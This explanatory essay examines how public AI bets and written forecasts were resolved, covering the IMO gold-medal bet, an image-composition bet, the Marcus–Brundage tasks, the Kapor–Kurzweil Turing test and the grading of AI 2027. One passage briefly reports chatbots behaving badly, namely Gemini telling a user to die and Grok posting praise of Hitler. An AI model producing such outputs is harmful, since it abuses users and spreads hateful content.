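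Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed terms. He would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough problems for gold, with no partial credit and within the students' limit of 4.5 hours a day. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He expected companies to grade their own work and would accept their grading if it looked defensible. Christiano thought it "not crazy" to count attempts made later in the year, if Yudkowsky preferred that, but he would have given that version a 10% chance instead of 8%. On July 12, the market stood at 45%.

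### Who marked the proofs

A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind then announced the same score for a version of Gemini. The threshold for gold was 35, so one point fewer would have meant silver.

Only Google had officially entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports that the contest's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI had three former medalists mark each of its model's proofs independently and finalized a score only when all three agreed.

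This difference hardly mattered for the bet. Google's result alone would have been enough, and Christiano had already agreed to accept a company's own marking. OpenAI also published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reasonably argues that somebody would have spotted an error serious enough to cost points.

It is much harder to check how the companies got their answers. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students could do far better if its leader rewrote the questions, gave hints, submitted only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdrew after a bad day. Christiano's terms excluded several of these practices, but official marking did not check for them. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review covered Gemini's answers but not the system or process that produced them. They also disclose that Google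 gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Anyone who counts either result as a win under Christiano's terms is trusting the company's account of how many attempts it made.

A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved yes, "with Paul confirming". *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the outcome was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mostly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem and neither model solved problem 6. But he had given separate probabilities for AI winning a gold medal and for it solving the hardest problem. He lost on the gold medal, but his 4% for the hardest problem looks good.

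Christiano had also fixed in advance which problem would count as the hardest, normally number 6. A commenter objected that a problem can be hard for students and easy for machines, and gave an example from 2005 that software might prove in one line. Christiano accepted that he should lose credit if an AI won that way. This didn't happen in 2025, when problem 6 was a combinatorics problem that neither model solved. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores at the 2026 contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. If the deadline had been a year later, Christiano would have been wrong about the hardest problem too.

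Other questions about the same contest had different outcomes. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved no on July 29, because both companies had used unreleased models. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in August 2025. Yudkowsky had been right to worry about the open-source condition, since he would have lost his bet under it.

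### What one gold medal is worth as evidence

Yudkowsky's Brier score on the gold medal was (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. Both are bad scores, because neither man expected it to happen. To see how far the result should move an onlooker from one man's view toward the other's, divide the probability each gave to what happened:

If an AI wins gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, in Yudkowsky's favor

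If no AI wins gold: 0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.10, in Christiano's favor

An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky's view a weight of two-thirds and Christiano's one-third. Without a gold medal, Christiano's weight would have risen only from 50% to about 52%. Christiano described the two possible updates as one bit and an eighth of a bit, where one bit doubles the odds. The difference is fair because Yudkowsky gave the less likely event a higher probability than Christiano did, so he deserves more credit when it happens.

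At this rate a public argument takes a long time to settle. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, a bet like this one moves an onlooker toward him by an average of

(0.16 × 1) − (0.84 × 0.13) ≈ 0.05 bits

Starting from equal trust, it would take about 67 independent bets of this kind to reach odds of ten to one in his favor.

Even a factor of two is probably too much. One commenter thought 1.05 was more sensible, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Say an onlooker thinks there is only a 10% chance that the two numbers reflect the men's deeper views of AI. Otherwise either view would have led to about 12%. The probabilities of a gold medal are then

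Yudkowsky's view: (0.10 × 0.16) + (0.90 × 0.12) = 0.124

Christiano's view: (0.10 × 0.08) + (0.90 × 0.12) = 0.116

The ratio falls to 1.07, which raises the onlooker's trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to less than 52%. An update in this range seems right. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The gold medal could still be important evidence about AI. Christiano had said in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds. He also thought it would be evidence against smooth progress and might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) is more skeptical, arguing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond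 anything a system had managed. If so, the medal depended a good deal on which problems the organizers happened to set.

### Five prompts for an image model

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to combine objects in a picture as instructed. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

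Alexander (2025) gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the two men would give the best available image model five prompts and generate ten images for each. The other prompts asked for a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win if at least one image was correct "in every particular" for three of the five prompts. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

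Alexander claimed victory that September in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, because he thought Google's Imagen model had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, asked his professional labelers to check the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. The terms specified a test on June 1, 2025, so even a perfect set of pictures in 2022 would not strictly have settled the bet.

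Chen's team checked again in January 2024, this time to settle a question in a forecasting contest, and gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Prediction-market traders had put a 62% chance on Alexander winning by the end of 2023, and some were furious. The bet's terms named Gwern as the judge, but by late 2024 this was no longer obvious to readers. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes Chen as apparently the official judge and expresses concern about his strictness.

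On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model produced correct pictures for all five prompts on the first try. Gwern ruled for Alexander, who asked Vitor for the $100 in his post. Gwern was willing to call the ball red, given the picture's yellow tint, but the color could not have changed the result because Alexander needed only three correct pictures.

The strict marking made up for a weakness in the terms. With ten images per prompt, a model that got each picture right only one time in ten, more or less by luck, would produce at least one correct picture for a given prompt with probability

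1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts would be about 77%, so it would probably have won the bet without being able to follow instructions reliably. Alexander came to think the graders were right to reject the earlier models, which got some pictures right "by coincidence".

It is less clear whether Alexander won the argument. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander has a strong case on the specifics but denies that AI has mastered building wholes out of parts. Alexander's own post partly supports Marcus. 4o still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven holding a key. The bet's five prompts had also been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them.

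The bet's terms were easier for Alexander to meet than his original claim. In June 2022 he had written that he expected these problems to go away "with a few months of future research". Nineteen months later, Chen's graders still found that the best model failed, so Alexander would have lost a bet on that claim. Vitor, who thought the problem might require something close to full human intelligence, was further off.

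### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses; if Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses.

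At those odds, Brundage should need to be more than 91% confident of winning. However, both men also pledged to donate their own sum whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 in any case. The bet decides only who picks the charities for the whole $22,000, and by that measure the odds are even.

A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the bet, and they can take months to deliberate. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the members, and they do not appear to have announced any. The judges are to consider whether a task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has attempted it. That avoids the problem with Metaculus's Atari game. A separate system for each task would not count, though some tailoring is allowed.

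Nobody has publicly ruled on any of the tasks, so the positions below are estimates.

| Task | Likely position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | Probably within reach |
| 2. Do the same for a new novel, reading between the lines | Very likely met |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Probably within reach if the system checks its sources |
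| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong evidence from turn-based games, less from fast ones |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably within reach |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Arguable, because "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | No accepted example |
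| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays on the same terms | No accepted example |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries on the same terms | Strong candidates in mathematics; human involvement is disputable |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach |

The evidence on games is that GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median person on ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzles. The obvious candidate for a discovery is OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, though the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here and how much the researchers contributed.

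If the judges accept the six tasks that look within reach or better (1 to 5 and 10), Brundage needs two of the remaining four. His best chances are the coding and discovery tasks. He could lose because the judges find too many bugs in the code, even in a year when AI is doing original mathematics.

A reader of the announcement complained that tasks 7, 8 and 9 require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and told Marcus he probably got a good deal. Another reader disagreed and thought the books and screenplays might be feasible. The complaint is largely right, because even if AI does all seven other tasks, Brundage still needs one of those three, and hardly anyone could do any of them. Marcus and Brundage themselves say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient humans.

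Marcus and Brundage claim less than the complaint suggests. They agree that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that AGI requires it. A win for Brundage would mean AI had done something remarkable, but a win for Marcus would not show that AGI had failed to arrive, whether AI completed three of the tasks or seven.

Some of the bet's wording is still unfinished. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the parties narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, and the AI must convert all of them correctly. The papers may rely on up to N pages of further reading, and N is "TBA". The obituary task was also clarified after publication. Early forecasters favored Marcus, with 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* giving him an 83% chance in January 2025.

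### Kapor, Kurzweil and 24 hours of conversation

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A copy of Kapor's (2002) *Bet 1* lists the stake as $20,000. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

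1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third with a middle position.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know.
3. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews.
4. Each judge then says whether each contestant is human or machine, and ranks all four from least human (1) to most human (4).
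5. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

With the ranking, lenient judging alone isn't enough for the computer to pass. If two judges called all four contestants human but ranked the computer last, the computer would meet the first condition but still fail, because its median rank would be 1, the lowest.

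The rules also cover the death or departure of a judge, unlike the question about Nick Bostrom's opinion of AGI. If Kurzweil or Kapor is unavailable and has not named a replacement, the foundation appoints someone to represent his published views. The foundation also holds a final test in 2029, so the bet does not depend on anyone volunteering.

Even this protocol has gaps. A session consists of at least three trials, each with separate interviews and votes, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 50% chance of passing each of three trials would have an 87.5% chance of success if it needed one pass, 50% if it needed two and 12.5% if it needed all three. The committee would have to choose the number, and two of its three members represent the bettors. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally.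 That excluded only hypothetical people in 2002, but read literally in 2026, it might exclude anyone who thinks with the help of a chatbot.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier test when some judges took it for a human in five-minute conversations. Some headlines announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, but the Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed Kurzweil nothing because their bet required much longer interviews. Kurzweil did not try to collect. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long run of dubious claims.

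GPT-4.5 did much better at San Diego, where people took it for the human 73% of the time. If three judges each had a 73% chance of being fooled, at least two of them would be fooled 82% of the time. But those conversations also lasted five minutes, and a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer or teach the contestant something and test it later. The persona that researchers gave GPT-4.5 would be allowed, since Kurzweil's rules let every contestant invent a life story. The two-hour test in Metaculus's strong question is closer to the bet, but it adds images and audio.

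Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. In October 2025, 525 people on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030, in response to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Three months earlier, Manifold's market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. The Manifold market resolves yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, which may explain part of the difference.

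### What holds the parties to a bet

None of the four bets puts much money at risk. Alexander stood to lose $100, Yudkowsky and Christiano stood to lose no money, and the other two bets send the money to charity. Manifold's traders traded millions in play money on the Olympiad market, so some of them probably cared more about a ruling than about the argument behind it.

Reputation matters more, but its effect depends on the parties' goodwill. Alexander could have insisted on his first claim, and Kurzweil could have tried to collect in 2014. Christiano could have argued in 2025 that OpenAI's methods were secret and that Google's model had received hints. Yudkowsky could then have appealed only to their readers, since no court or exchange was available to settle the dispute.

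Because Christiano had given a dated number, he also had to explain his mistake. He had first thought a gold medal was significantly more than five years away, then raised his probability within days after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he wrote that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a subject he knew well, and that wanting to stay consistent had probably kept his final number too low. He also blamed how the bet was chosen, because Yudkowsky had picked the Christiano prediction he most disagreed with. This is a problem with judging forecasters by their bets. Opponents look for a forecaster's weakest claim, and a loss on that claim may be poor evidence about the rest.

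People can also avoid this kind of accountability by refusing to bet. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a wager on AGI, using early versions of some of the tasks that he and Brundage later agreed on. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how other people's contributions raised the pot to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

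## The grading of AI 2027 and other written forecasts

Unlike bettors, people who grade their own written forecasts have no opponent to object to a generous ruling, only their readers. They also choose which of their sentences count as predictions, how to combine the results, and how to handle predictions they worded badly.

The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The writers tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and said their goal was predictive accuracy. But a story has no resolution criteria, so once 2025 was over, they had to work out how to grade it.

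### A grade for speed

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each numerical prediction rather than marking it right or wrong. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months, compared with two or three in the scenario, so OpenAI's valuation grew at between a third and a half of the predicted pace. Lifland later put the figure at 44%.

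| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | Between them, or slightly ahead | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leader's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
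| Speed-up of AI software research | A rise over 2025 | Year-end level close to the scenario's starting level | Behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly as described, though the largest training run may not have grown | Mostly on pace |

Overall, Kokotajlo and Lifland put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

A multiplier makes sense for a forecast that is mostly about timing, because a yes-or-no score would grade a company that reaches $500 billion four months late the same as one that never reaches it. But a multiplier sets no point at which the forecast has failed. If a trend stopped altogether, its multiplier would fall a little each month, and the grade would still indicate slow progress toward the predicted event.

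### How the averaging moved the grade

The 65% comes from averaging within categories first and then across them. This method gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether means or medians were used. Averaging the 15 individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and a direct average gives those seven nearly half the weight. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the category average because their main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power will make an AI, and they can track capability itself. That is a good reason, and the category average also gave them the lower grade. But they chose the weights after seeing the results, and someone who thought computing power was the most important part of the scenario could have defended the direct average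 of 84%.

They use the multiplier to put new dates on the rest of the story, so the choice matters for more than pride. The scenario's takeoff, its run from automated coding to superintelligence, begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At a constant pace, the new date is

April 2025 + (21 months / pace)

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 |
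| Headline | 65% | December 2027 |
| Single predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 |
| Single predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 |

The same 15 results can therefore support dates almost a year apart. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own estimate of the takeoff even later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

The result on the coding measure, METR's time horizon at 80% success, depends on which forecast curve is used. Progress was 1.04 times the expected pace when compared with a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times when compared with the graph the AI Futures Project originally shared, because the curve on that graph contained an error. A prediction market would probably have used the original graph, since the public saw that one, but the corrected curve is better evidence of what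 the model implied. The AI Futures Project reported both numbers, so readers can choose between them.

The same difficulty will arise for 2026. In the older model's central run, AI can handle tasks about three work weeks long by the end of the year. In a trajectory from the newer model, also built to match the scenario's speed, it can handle tasks about a year long, or roughly 17 times longer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked which of the two was the prediction.

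### The starting level for research speed-up

The worst grade was for AI software R&D uplift, Kokotajlo and Lifland's term for how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. After publication, a randomized trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that they had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start.

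Some invented numbers show what this does to the grade. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50 over the year. The forecasters later decide that it really rose from 1.00 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting level, the pace is

(1.25 − 1.20) / (1.50 − 1.20) = 0.17

Measured from the revised one, it is

(1.25 − 1.00) / (1.50 − 1.20) = 0.83

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured from the original level, and their actual grade was 17%. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, focused on that figure. He argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. He also argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction.

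Both forecasters replied in the comments. Kokotajlo wrote that the line had about the slope they expected but was lower, and that they were being "pretty harsh" on themselves. Lifland added that uplift was an educated guess, unlike the other measures. He also described the pace as 17% slower than predicted, which would be a grade of 83%. This was probably a slip, since he was explaining in the same comment why the number was so low. Newman corrected his post in two places and said he should have asked them before publishing.

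The low grade is a fair record of the forecast, because *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would be helping researchers at the end of 2025, whatever the reason. But using the grade as a multiplier for the rest of the scenario is misleading, because most of the shortfall already existed on the scenario's first day.

Newman's point about weights still holds after the correction. Kokotajlo replied that revenue, which he considers a direct sign of real-world ability, had by then passed the scenario's figures. Newman agreed that the revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied.

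By November 2026, the assessment of research speed had reversed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

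This figure covers all AI progress at one company, so it is not a direct replacement for the 17%. Readers also have little to check it against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the scenario could be either behind or ahead of reality.

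### Grading sentences instead of numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. Some of these were hard to get wrong. They admitted that a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it and called it an easy prediction.

In other cases, the forecasters had to decide how literally to read their own predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Agents did become more autonomous, but not especially through those programs, and the forecasters judged the "spirit of the prediction" correct. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In 2025, xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler under the name "MechaHitler". A footnote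 in *AI 2027* had excluded behavior that users deliberately provoked, but this episode was only partly provoked, so the forecasters left it as a potential counterexample.

AI 2027 predicted that the fictional company OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The graders clearly marked this prediction down, putting the real leader's margin at zero to two months. A reader asked which company the leader was, since the grading did not name one.

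Readers found other gaps. One pointed out that the scenario's Agent-1 seemed to need a time horizon of between a week and a month, which no model had reached, and asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. Another noticed that companies were releasing their best coding models within a month or so, while the scenario had suggested a much longer period of secret use. The graders replied that this was right and that they had forgotten to mention it. There is no sign that they left it out to improve the grade, but a forecaster grading a long text can miss a failed prediction by not noticing that the text made it.

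### The regrade and an outside count

In August 2026 the same team graded the scenario again and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of its pace (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo used about 75%.

Part of the ten-point rise from 65% reflected real progress, since revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it by the spring. Part may also come from changes in the method. The AI Futures Project dropped its old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified scores had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. It also dropped the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well, and split research uplift into separate public and internal estimates. There is no February score under the August rules, so it is impossible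 to say how much of the rise was progress.

Dropping old predictions is sensible for estimating the current pace, but it is a poor way to keep a record because it removes early misses.

The team said its biggest error was on public salience, a survey measure of how much Americans worry about AI. The measure had not moved, although AI seemed to the team much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better one. They also marked a section called "China Wakes Up" as more of a miss, since China had not merged its AI projects into one. They graded China's position leniently. The scenario had China's best models about six months behind OpenBrain's. The real gap is given as about seven months in one copy of the August update and about four in another, but in both the team judged the prediction basically right.

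*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September 2025, and concluded that reality was "roughly one month behind". Those forecasts were less than five months old when they fell due, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace.

An independent tracker run from Hamburg splits the AI 2027 scenario into 53 predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's creator adds the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Excluding the 9 predictions that can't be tested yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Also excluding the 13 emerging ones gives 27 of 31, or 87%.

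The creator also says that most of the scenario's capability predictions are running late, while those on security and government have tended to come true early. Only four predictions are marked as behind, so many of the late ones must have a more favorable label. The "on track" label is also generous because it counts forecasts of events that have not happened as successes.

### A choice no company will make

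The scenario's most important milestones are harder to grade than any of its predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now center on the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The definition has the advantage of needing no benchmark that could leak or go out of date. It also handles uneven abilities well, because an AI that writes 99% of a company's code would not qualify if the company still needed the people who write the rest.

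No company will ever have to choose between its engineers and its AI, because it can keep both. Layoffs, or a lack of them, would not settle whether a company has passed the threshold, since it might cut engineers to save money long before AI could replace them, or keep them afterward to supervise the AI. A resolver could ask managers which they would give up, but the question is hypothetical and the managers have a commercial interest in the answer.

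The August update uses three proxies to forecast the milestone. None of them is a test for it:

| Proxy | What forecasters must assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's coding time horizon | The length of task that corresponds to an Automated Coder | It is unclear whether any finite length does |
| Coding uplift | How many times faster engineers work with AI now, and at the milestone | Present estimates differ greatly |
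| The leading AI developer's revenue | The revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power serves customers |

The time horizon is the most measurable of the three, but the threshold is a matter of opinion. Kokotajlo's median requirement was a task of three years until April 2026, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. If they kept doing so, dividing the requirement by three would bring the milestone forward by

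log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

without any change in the trend itself. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, for several reasons of which this was one.

Forecasters have a clearer idea of what coding uplift would be at the milestone, but they disagree about what it is today. A simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

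log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. His lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward. Starting from that figure would delay the date to about spring 2030. Responses to an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, and starting from that figure would bring the date forward to September 2027.

The survey trend is also shaky, because it compares a median of 1.25 among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool with a later average that used a different formula. By November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) could cite a figure of about 12 from informal reports by Anthropic's staff, though that figure was for research work in general.

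All three proxies gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the forecasters had measured the inputs instead of estimating them. They tried not to look at results while choosing numbers, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before choosing his numbers.

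The AI Futures Project defines its next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, by a similar choice between AI and the best human researchers. In November, all of the update's writers thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%. He also observed that AI would not take over its own development at one fixed moment. The two sides could therefore still disagree at the end of 2027 about who was right.

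### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts

Cotra's forecasts were easier to test. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. She graded all ten in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Area | 80% forecast | August verdict | 20% forecast | August verdict |
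|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Very close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet, but possible |
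| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Apart from the wedding, the clear verdicts came from tasks with a public result, such as the perfect Olympiad scores and Claude Fable's completion of a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. The verdict on the wedding was clear because Cotra, who works at METR, expected she would have heard of the first wedding an AI planned from start to finish, and might well have attended it.

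The birthday party should have been easier to judge, since an AI seemed able to do every step. Fable thought someone had probably done it without publicizing it, Sol thought probably not, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. She added that an AI might manage the party only with more setup and expense than any parent would accept. She had not specified in her forecast whether that would count.

Cotra's forecast about AI writing a mathematics paper became ambiguous because it combined two abilities, solving problems and explaining the results, that turned out to arrive separately. By the summer, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked, and Cotra posted on X that the forecast had been overtaken. Several people replied that AI still could not explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. She had mostly been thinking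 about the mathematics when she wrote "write a paper", so she called the forecast beaten "in spirit", but noted that AI might not meet the literal wording even by December.

Her generous reading of the AI worsened her own score. She had given the paper a 20% chance, so her Brier score is 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no. Over ten forecasts, that one ruling changes her average by 0.06.

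Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would accomplish about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August, with more than four months left, it had done or probably done three of the easier ones, and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

She was wary of drawing larger conclusions. Her most useful reason, given in a footnote, is that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. This is because a company can often build practice problems and an automatic grader for a task if someone can describe success in a sentence. An Olympiad problem has a marking scheme, but nobody has written one for planning a good wedding, which depends on guessing what a couple would want when the caterer cancels.

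This biases any set of questions written to be scored. The forecasts that remain after careful drafting are mostly about test-like tasks, so AI will tend to look further along on them than in ordinary work. A forecaster who expected fast progress on such tasks and slow progress everywhere else could be right about both but get credit only for the first. Ten forecasts are too few to measure the effect, and Cotra's results fit it only loosely. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, but progress in game design, which relies on taste, was also a little ahead.

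### Half credit

Cotra left her unclear cases unresolved, while the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives such cases half a point. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit.

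A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a condition: the event was smaller than predicted, another company did it, or a number came close to the threshold. The choice of scoring rule matters moderately over the whole record but a great deal for the 2025 predictions, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. The 2025 score is 20% under the strict rule and 45% with half credit for partials, and it would be 70% with full credit.

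The report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat those graded partly correct "with appropriate suspicion". It gives a reason for every verdict and leaves the original wording unedited. Its percentages can't be compared with a Brier score because its predictions have no probabilities attached. A 48% record would be poor for safe predictions but good for long shots, and the report says most of its predictions are long shots.

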